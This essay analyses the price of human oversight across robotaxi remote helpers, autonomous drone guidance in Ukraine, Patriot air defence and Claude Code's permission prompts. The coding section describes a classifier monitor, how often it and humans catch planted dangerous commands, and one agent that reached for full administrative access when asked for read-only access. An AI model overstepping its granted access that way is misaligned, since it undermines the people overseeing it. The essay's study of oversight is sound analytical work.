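| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |

Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal rule limits them. Markey's office considers this a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But that figure, like the laboratory thresholds for robot arms, applies to steering. The office found no research that sets a limit for remote assistance.

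Delays of this size probably matter little when a helper is only answering a query from the car. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the helper takes to look at the scene. About half of its helpers work in the Philippines, and the signal's round trip adds only about a fifth of a second.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often its helpers intervene, which is a more serious gap. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether helpers are a rare backup or part of routine driving. Waymo said in its reply that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a helper answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Its cars have evidently become better at getting around obstacles, but these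 percentages don't show how often the cars still request help with other things.

The companies also differ in how they protect helpers' attention. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks.

### How many cars one helper can serve

Olsen and Goodrich's neglect time, the time a machine can work without attention, gives another way to calculate fan-out:

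$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

The added 1 is the machine the person is currently handling. If one of Vay's remote drivers spent 10 minutes delivering and collecting a car that the customer drove for 50 minutes, the fan-out would be 6.

Now suppose, with invented rates, that each robotaxi asks for help once an hour and that an answer takes 30 seconds. Each car then runs for 59.5 minutes without help, 119 times as long as the answer takes, so the fan-out is 119 + 1 = 120. A fleet of 3,000 cars keeps 25 helpers busy on average. With 70 on duty, each is busy 36% of the time.

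The spare capacity is easily enough to cover chance variation. If the cars send questions independently of one another, the number being answered at any moment will nearly always be between 10 and 40, and will practically never reach 70.

But a single event can make many cars request help at the same time. At three times the normal rate, the fleet sends 9,000 requests an hour. The helpers can answer only 8,400, so the queue grows by 600 an hour for as long as that rate lasts.

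With a pool this large, a manager who watched only waiting times might see no problem until shortly before the queue began to grow. At two and two-thirds times the normal rate, the helpers would be busy 95% of the time, yet a question would wait an average of only a few seconds for a free helper.

If cars stop while they wait, the queue eventually levels off, because stopped cars send no new requests. At three times the normal request rate, about 130 cars would be waiting at any moment, each for nearly a minute. At six times, each car would wait about 11 minutes for a helper, and more than half the fleet would be standing still and disrupting traffic.

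### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the car sometimes requests confirmation from a helper before it goes. Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that helpers usually deal with these requests promptly and that its cars wait until they do.

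According to Waymo, its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that California's rules classify as stops the car could not end without outside help. Some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car in the rest.

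Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and blames the delays on a "concentrated spike" in requests. That explanation is correct but incomplete. In the invented example, dark signals alone would not have overloaded the helpers. Even if the cars had asked for help at all 7,000, answering at 30 seconds each would have taken 58 hours of work, which 70 helpers could have done in 50 minutes.

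Helpers may have taken much longer to answer at a jammed junction, or cars may have sent more requests as the traffic around them changed. Waymo also sends each request only to a helper with the right certification, which may have left far fewer than 70 people able to answer it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that the company may also have sorted and assigned requests poorly, which could have made delays keep growing beyond what a shortage of helpers would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have needed to free particular cars first. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), similarly called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

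Much of the disruption affected people outside the company. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout.

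Smith thinks such stops raise doubts about whether these cars belong at Level 4. A car qualifies for that level if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place while it waits for help. If it instead pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not, Smith says it is arguably a Level 3 car, which relies on a person to take over when the software reaches its limits.

Waymo responded by reducing the cars' need for remote confirmation. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. Now it can mark an area as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions more decisively, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company also told city supervisors it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people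 it had added.

With the software change, cars no longer need a helper's approval for the affected crossings. The more often helpers had told cars not to go, the more human control this gives up. Waymo must have the refusal rate in its logs, but it has not disclosed it.

To keep the human check, Zoox monitors how busy its remote helpers are and, if necessary, adds staff or makes fewer robotaxis available. Customers may wait longer for a ride, but the cars on the road can still get an answer. This works only if the company reacts before cars start queuing for help, because cars that are already stuck can't easily leave the road.

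### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped, as state law requires, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Unlike the cars in San Francisco, which waited too long for an answer, this car got one quickly, but it would have done better to keep waiting.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives federal investigators' findings so far on a car that sent a remote helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

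All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard can work when the car's sensors contradict the advice, as they did with the cyclist. In Austin, the software asked for help because it could not confidently identify what it was detecting, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. One remedy would be to keep the car stopped unless two helpers independently agreed that it could pass. That would double the work for these questions, but they are presumably a small share of the total.

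Markey's office asked whether the helper lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to be the cause. Waymo's helpers without American licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The bus was standing still with its stop arms out, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same thing.

Removing the helper would not necessarily have made the cars safer around school buses. By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled the software that month. It is unclear how many of those passes involved a helper, and nobody outside the company knows how many correct answers helpers have given about school buses. A single wrong answer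 shows that the safeguard can fail, but not whether helpers make the cars better or worse at this task.

### New rules for bigger fleets

Waymo's fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of 43 cars per helper, it would need about 470 helpers on duty. To manage with 70, it would have to cut requests per car by 85%. Waymo expects better software to keep reducing the request rate, but a lower average would not by itself prevent a surge like December's, when one event affected hundreds of cars.

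In April 2026, California adopted rules that address several of these problems. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that remote drivers and assistants must meet licensing and training standards, and that the state may limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations* adds that companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and that local officials can close areas to driverless cars during emergencies. The 30-second limit addresses the hotline that left dispatchers on hold, but it doesn't cover the cars' own requests, which caused the jams.

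There is still no federal standard. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate remote assistance and is working on a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Its supporters say it would create national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency services, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

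Some proposals would limit how many cars each person can serve. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a November bill in Washington, DC, that would let a city agency set the ratio of remote operators to cars, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. The effect on costs would depend on the ratio chosen. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, though they have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, Waymo's February fleet would have needed 1,000 people instead of 70.

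A strict ratio would make a backlog less likely, but most of the extra helpers would be idle on ordinary days. A limit on how long a stopped car may wait for an answer would address the danger more directly. A company could meet that limit with more helpers, fewer cars or software that asks for help less often, though the last option would reduce human control.

A proposed ordinance in Minneapolis would go much further and put a paid safety monitor inside each car (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). The monitor could move the car out of an ambulance's way without waiting for a remote helper. But the company would again have to pay one person for every car on the road, which is most of the labour that driverless taxis were meant to save.

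## Drones and air defence

A robotaxi that loses contact with its remote helpers can usually stop and wait, but a small attack drone that loses contact with its pilot usually crashes. In the war in Ukraine, both sides fly huge numbers of these drones and try to break each other's radio links, so an army whose drones can fly without the link gains an immediate advantage. Rivalry should therefore be more likely to make people hand control to machines in this war than elsewhere.

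### What a lost link costs

The most common type, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, is a small aircraft with four propellers. Its pilot wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera, and steers every movement by hand. The picture and the commands both travel by radio. Hills and buildings block the signal, and jammers and other drones on the same frequency interfere with it. The cheap models have no onboard navigation equipment, so they can't navigate when the commands stop.

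*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports the results of a Ukrainian drone team with which Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months. By the team's own count, 43% of its sorties hit the target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, Ukrainian jamming about another 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much human control lowered the hit rate. Excluding the 37% of sorties that failed because of the radio, the team hit its target in 43 of every 63 sorties, or 68%. A drone that didn't need the radio might therefore have raised the hit rate by about 25 percentage points, if the lost drones would have done as well as the others. The estimate may not apply to harder targets, since another weapon had already struck most of the team's targets.

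The count leaves out missions that the team declined in advance because of weather, faults or jamming. Including them would lower the success rate to between 20% and 30%. Some of these failures are unrelated to human control. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, and in about 10% of sorties the drone reached its target but did not explode.

### Letting the drone finish the flight

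One response is terminal guidance, in which software flies the last stretch. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and confirms it. The software then tracks the target through the camera and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails.

The best-known figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It puts the success rate at about 10% to 20% without automatic guidance and 70% to 80% with it. With guidance, units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

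The evidence for these rates is that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct. That is much weaker evidence than a trial in which the same pilots attack similar targets with and without guidance. The companies Bondar spoke to include makers of guidance systems, which have an interest in reporting a large difference between guided and unguided drones. Pilots may also save guided drones for targets that suit guidance, such as vehicles in the open.

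The gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10% to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30% to 50%. Guidance that succeeds 70% to 80% of the time would multiply the usual rate by five to eight, but the skilled pilots' rate by only 1.4 to 2.7. The guidance usually brings the drone to a tank or trench but not to a chosen point on it, so a hit can achieve less than it seems to.

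DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports preliminary data showing a similar jump in one brigade that used a guidance module made by a company called The Fourth Law.

| Source | Without automatic guidance | With it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, overall | 10–20% | 70–80% | Agreement among interviewees |
| CSIS, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Not given | Interviews with operators |
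| DroneXL | 20% | 80% | Preliminary data from one brigade |
| Jajcay | 43% | Not given | One team's own count |

Jajcay's count makes the upper figures more believable, since 68% of the team's sorties succeeded when the radio did not fail. It also suggests a worthwhile improvement, from 43% to 70%, but one much smaller than the fourfold gain in the brigade's data.

A drone operator whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and did poorly against vehicles moving over uneven ground. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) described the AI in both sides' new drones as limited.

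The technology has spread quickly since then. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of all the drones it bought that year. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the military wanted to raise this share to at least half in 2025. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that the guidance became widespread on small drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing drones, which attack supply convoys far behind the front, in 2026. Axe thinks the guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. Such wide use suggests that units find the guidance worthwhile, but doesn't establish how often the drones hit their targets.

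More recent figures don't isolate the effect of guidance software. Litnarovych's *Ukraine’s Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%* gives an overall figure, in which the effect of guidance can't be separated from that of better pilots or better drones. In November 2026 the commander of Ukraine's National Guard, Oleksandr Pivnenko, wrote in *Три хвилини на ціль* (Ukrinform, 2026) that the frequency of hits had doubled that year. It is unclear how much of this came from software, because the National Guard had also moved most of its drones to a different kind of link.

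### Keeping the pilot in control by cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The picture and the commands travel through the cable, so a radio jammer can't interrupt them. The pilot steers until impact and can call off the attack in the last second. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* adds that these drones are hard to detect, because many defences look for radio signals.

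Fiber-optic drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, in response to Ukraine's incursion into the Russian region of Kursk, according to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026). They could also reach places that radio-controlled drones could not, such as forest roads that had been safe because the trees blocked radio signals, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist quoted in RFE/RL's *Fiber-Optic Drones The New Must-Have In Ukraine War*.

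The cable makes the drone less mobile. It can catch on obstacles, and a pilot who circles a target or doubles back may tangle it and lose control. Several operators told Jajcay that they resisted using fibre-optic drones for reasons like these. According to DRONELIFE (2025), the added weight of the cable and its unwinding gear also limits the drone's speed, range and payload. The drones now leave broken fibre scattered across the battlefields.

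Range has improved a good deal. Jajcay (2025) described 10 km cables. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions some of 50 km, and Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, found 100 km reels on sale in Russia. Usable range can fall short of the reel's length, because each extra kilometre adds weight and another chance of a snag.

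By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (2026). NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) describes Russia also using more of them on several parts of the front in November. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had proved "far more effective" than AI targeting. He gave no hit rates, but armies under this much pressure are unlikely to buy so much cable unless it works.

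In 2025, Jajcay put the cost of a drone with 10 km of cable at about twice that of a similar radio-controlled one, so it would have to hit twice as often to cost the same per hit. If radio-controlled drones hit 43% of the time, which is Jajcay's figure, the cabled drone would need to hit 86% of the time, which is probably too much to expect. If they hit 10% to 20% of the time, which is CSIS's figure, it would need only 20% to 40%. The cable is worth its price where jamming is heavy, but may not be where the radio usually works.

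The price of fibre has since risen from about $4 per kilometre in spring to $30 in November, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Nikolaev (2026) in *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине*, an article from a Russian state outlet. At $30 per kilometre, 10 km costs $300 and 50 km costs $1,500, whereas all the materials for one of Jajcay's radio-controlled sorties cost about $500. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* attributes the rise to competition from builders of AI data centres. It reports that Russia has secured 37 million miles of cable, while a Ukrainian firm faces prices ten times higher than before.

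### Two answers to one oversight cost

Terminal guidance and cable both recover performance lost to jamming, but cable leaves the pilot with more control. A pilot flying by cable can react to anything the camera shows, and can steer away if a child runs out beside a target truck. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the truck but can call off the attack afterwards only if the radio still works. A person decides to attack, but whenever the link is down, the machine carries out the last stretch at level 7 or above on the ten-level scale.

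A pilot whose radio fails can no longer call off the strike, whether or not the drone is guided. Guidance still adds a risk, because it lets a drone that would probably have missed hit the target the pilot selected, even if the situation has changed. The risk grows with the time between the pilot's choice and the impact. Little is likely to change in a few seconds, but if a drone flies alone for several minutes, civilians could be around the target by the time it arrives.

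Guidance also replaces some of the pilot's skill. CSIS reports that pilots work with signal delays of two to three seconds. In that time, a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres, so a pilot chasing it by hand has to guess where it will be. Soldiers learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day, while Ukraine's basic course for drone pilots lasts about five weeks. Fibre-optic drones need at least as much skill as radio-controlled ones, and pilots say they are harder to fly.

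Neither method yet greatly reduces the number of pilots needed. Each drone still needs a pilot to find and confirm its target, so the fan-out, or number of drones per pilot, stays close to one. This need for pilots may create more pressure for autonomy than jamming does, because Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants to take them out of direct combat. The Fourth Law hopes eventually to sell drones that need only a launch and a point on the map. Pilots would then no longer choose the target, as they still do with terminal guidance.

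CSIS found in 2025 that people still made the decisions to attack, and UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported in September 2026 that AI still could not fully replace the operator. In December 2024, Ukraine carried out an assault near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but it still relied on remote pilots. This restraint may not last, since CSIS says the main obstacle to fuller autonomy was that the technology wasn't ready. Even under extreme pressure, both armies first avoided jamming by using fibre-optic cable, which kept a pilot at the controls, but a shortage of fibre now threatens that solution. A guidance module costs $50 to $100, according to CSIS, and unlike the price of cable, its price doesn't rise with distance.

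### Approving a shot or stopping one

An air-defence crew often has less time than a drone pilot. Its radar detects an object, a computer works out what the object probably is, and a person or a machine has to decide whether to fire before the object arrives. If a missile travels at 1 km per second and the radar detects it 60 km away, all of this has to happen within a minute.

A crew can supervise such a system by approving each shot (level 5) or only by vetoing shots (level 6). The two differ in practice when the crew is too busy to respond. A system that needs approval then holds its fire and may let a missile through, whereas one that the crew can only veto shoots and may hit a friendly aircraft.

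Suppose 12 missiles arrive within the same minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to check each one. If the operator must approve every shot, the system can fire at only six missiles, and the other six get through. If the system fires unless the operator vetoes the shot, it can fire at all 12, but the operator still has time to check only six, so human control over the rest is nominal.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

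The American Patriot system can work either way. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked its normal links to headquarters because its communications equipment was still in transit.

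The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on general threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person approved the shot, but had little basis for rejecting the computer's classification.

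In the second case, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people involved seem to have thought they could still decide whether to fire.

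In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. The board traced the shootdowns of friendly aircraft to poor identification, weak sharing of information between air-defence units, and Patriot's largely automatic operation, which relied on operators trained to trust the software. Operating this way would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews faced a few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

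Rare errors matter more when real threats are also rare. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. Suppose the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties. It would then raise about four false alarms, compared with nine for real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. Firing without checking can therefore be a mistake even when the computer is right about friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time.

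More human involvement would not have been enough. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent years studying Patriot crews, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a person in the control loop is a poor safeguard without the training to judge what the system reports. The Tornado case supports this view, since the approval step was in place and failed. Restoring real control would have slowed the crews somewhat, but they had only nine missiles to engage in the whole campaign and could probably have accepted the delay most of the time.

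The case for automatic fire is much stronger against drones than against crewed aircraft, as long as the system can reliably tell them apart. If it hit a friendly drone by mistake, the army would lose a cheap machine rather than an aircraft and its crew. The Fourth Law's plans include small sentry drones that would guard a trench and launch by themselves when an enemy drone approached. Human control depends on communications in air defence, as it does in attack. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that problems with the Starlink satellite network were threatening Ukraine's recent progress against jet-powered drones.

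### What the rules require

American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate.

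The 2023 version also requires realistic testing and a review by senior officials, both before development of an autonomous weapon begins and again before forces use it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

Much of the automation described above would not need the review. The directive exempts weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, which would cover a drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has marked. It also exempts human-supervised defences that protect crewed bases or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, which appears to include Patriot's automatic mode. The directive binds only American forces, and CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon.

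No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. Talks in Geneva under the UN convention on conventional weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, adds that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

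Press reports disagreed about how much this achieved. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented it as a step towards an agreement, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said efforts to set rules had stalled. The countries did not decide whether the rules will be binding, so the outcome does not yet restrict anything.

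The wording of a rule on human control will matter a great deal for drones. A rule that a person must select each target would allow both fibre-optic drones and terminal guidance as Ukraine has used it. A rule that a person must be able to stop an attack until impact would still allow fibre-optic drones but forbid guidance that continues after the radio link fails. Countries that have already bought large numbers of drones with terminal guidance are unlikely to accept the second rule, particularly while fibre is scarce.

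## Coding agents that wait for people

A coding agent waits because the programmer is busy with something else, not because the link between them is jammed or slow. It may need permission to run a command, or it may have finished a piece of work that a person has to read before deciding what comes next. An automated check can handle many requests for permission, but it can't determine what the programmer wants.

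Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and earns more when customers let it work longer. Its findings in favour of lighter supervision therefore need a critical reading, but few others have records on this scale. In one analysis of about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### Permission prompts and ways to avoid them

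Under its original settings, Claude Code asked the user before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. To fix one bug, the agent might ask once to edit a file, again to run the tests and a third time to edit the file again. It waited for the user's answer each time, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale.

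A user can reduce the number of prompts with an *allow-rule*, which lists commands the agent may run without asking. A narrow rule might cover only the project's own tests, while a broad one might allow any Python program, including one that deletes files.

A *sandbox* is a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can act freely because it can't reach anything outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. Much useful work, such as updating a shared database, also requires access outside the sandbox.

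With automated review, a second program called a classifier checks each action before it runs. Anthropic's version, auto mode, blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return.

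If the classifier allows an action, the user finds out afterwards or not at all, so most of the agent's work moves to level 7 or above. How much control people lose in practice depends on how well they were using their veto.

### What the prompts cost

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that automated review would become the default for individual subscribers and teams on 14 August. In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories Anthropic published the same day, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Among business customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

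If the approval prompts caused that whole difference, manual approval would have reduced output by a fifth, far less than the sevenfold slowdown in the hypothetical job with fifteen waits. But these users chose the setting themselves. People who run several agents at once have the most to gain from it, and they would probably produce more pull requests anyway. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or usefulness.

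The comparison may also mislead in the other direction, because many of the remaining users were already avoiding the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and most of those rules permitted nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The oversight cost could therefore be more than a fifth for someone who approved every action.

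Fewer interruptions save a lot of time when the user is away, but little when the user is at the desk and answers within seconds. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 pm, and it worked until 5 am and left three pull requests. With manual approval, it could have stopped at its first prompt and waited until morning.

Users were already leaving agents alone for longer before the default changed. Pinkston (2026), in *Anthropic Study Reveals AI Agents Run 45 Minutes Autonomously as Trust Builds*, reports that the longest Claude Code runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic attributed this to growing trust, but the agents were also improving, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from trust.

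### What the prompts catch

Users approved 97% of the permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive user might approve an even higher share.

Planting a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, since only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same 1,053 commands to the classifier.

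People refused 143 of them, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

As the bottom row shows, people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

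Those few catches can take many hours of a person's time. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and each prompt takes 10 seconds to answer. A person working alone who caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate would stop one for every 20 hours spent answering prompts. If the person answered the same prompts with the classifier in place, they would stop one additional dangerous command for roughly every 490 hours.

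The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. The testers' decline is approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session does not explain why they let through about five in six dangerous commands at the start. Showing them fewer prompts would therefore not have been enough.

The participants may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work. They also had nothing of their own at stake. A programmer guarding a company's live database would probably read more carefully than someone paid to work in a test environment, so 13.6% may be too low for the cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

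The classifier's 89% has a different weakness, which is that Anthropic reports no false alarm rate alongside it. A check that blocked every command would score 100% on this test and be useless. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which suggests the classifier seldom gets in the way but doesn't show how many of the blocks were right.

The planted commands were also obvious. When the British safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier on deliberately deceptive cases, the classifier missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes another outside test, in which the classifier missed a large share of risky actions when it was unclear what the user had permitted.

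Anthropic's evidence from real work is consistent with its experiment, but weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some of this gap may come from differences in the work, since users chose their own setting and flagged sessions are not typical.

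The experiment is still the strongest evidence available on permission prompts, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these objections to explain fully. A replication by someone who doesn't sell the classifier would be useful.

### People read plans more closely

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for a whole job, but only 3% of its permission prompts for individual commands.

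Users may reject a safe plan because they have thought of something better or described the job badly the first time. Both are good reasons for an agent to ask before it carries out a plan. Only the user knows whether a new payment page should replace the old one or run beside it, and a wrong guess could waste hours of the agent's work. When an agent asks to run a single shell command, the user is rarely the best judge of the answer.

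The engineers in Vorwerck's account have set their own limits on automatic approval. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding, but he checks each review Claude writes of a colleague's pull request before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a health technology company, has stopped the classifier from approving emails and chat messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at Gusto returns to checking each step by hand when an agent works on the company's live systems.

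Anthropic chose these customers, so they are not a random sample. But it makes sense that they take back control where a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect someone else. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its staff told the software developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

### Why waiting time overstates the loss

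Even with fewer permission prompts, people still have to give agents work and judge the results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied this inside the company and found that by August 2026, the agents employees directed in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, this figure excludes agents running entirely by themselves, and the study combined usage records, calendars and surveys with 17 long interviews.

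Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions was spent waiting for a person. The agents would not necessarily do five times as much if nobody had to attend to them, as an invented example shows.

Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes on each instruction, and the programmer needs 5 minutes to read the result and write the next one. By the formula used for robotaxis, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3. With three agents, the programmer is always busy and handles 12 results an hour. Each agent waits for 5 of every 15 minutes, or a third of its time.

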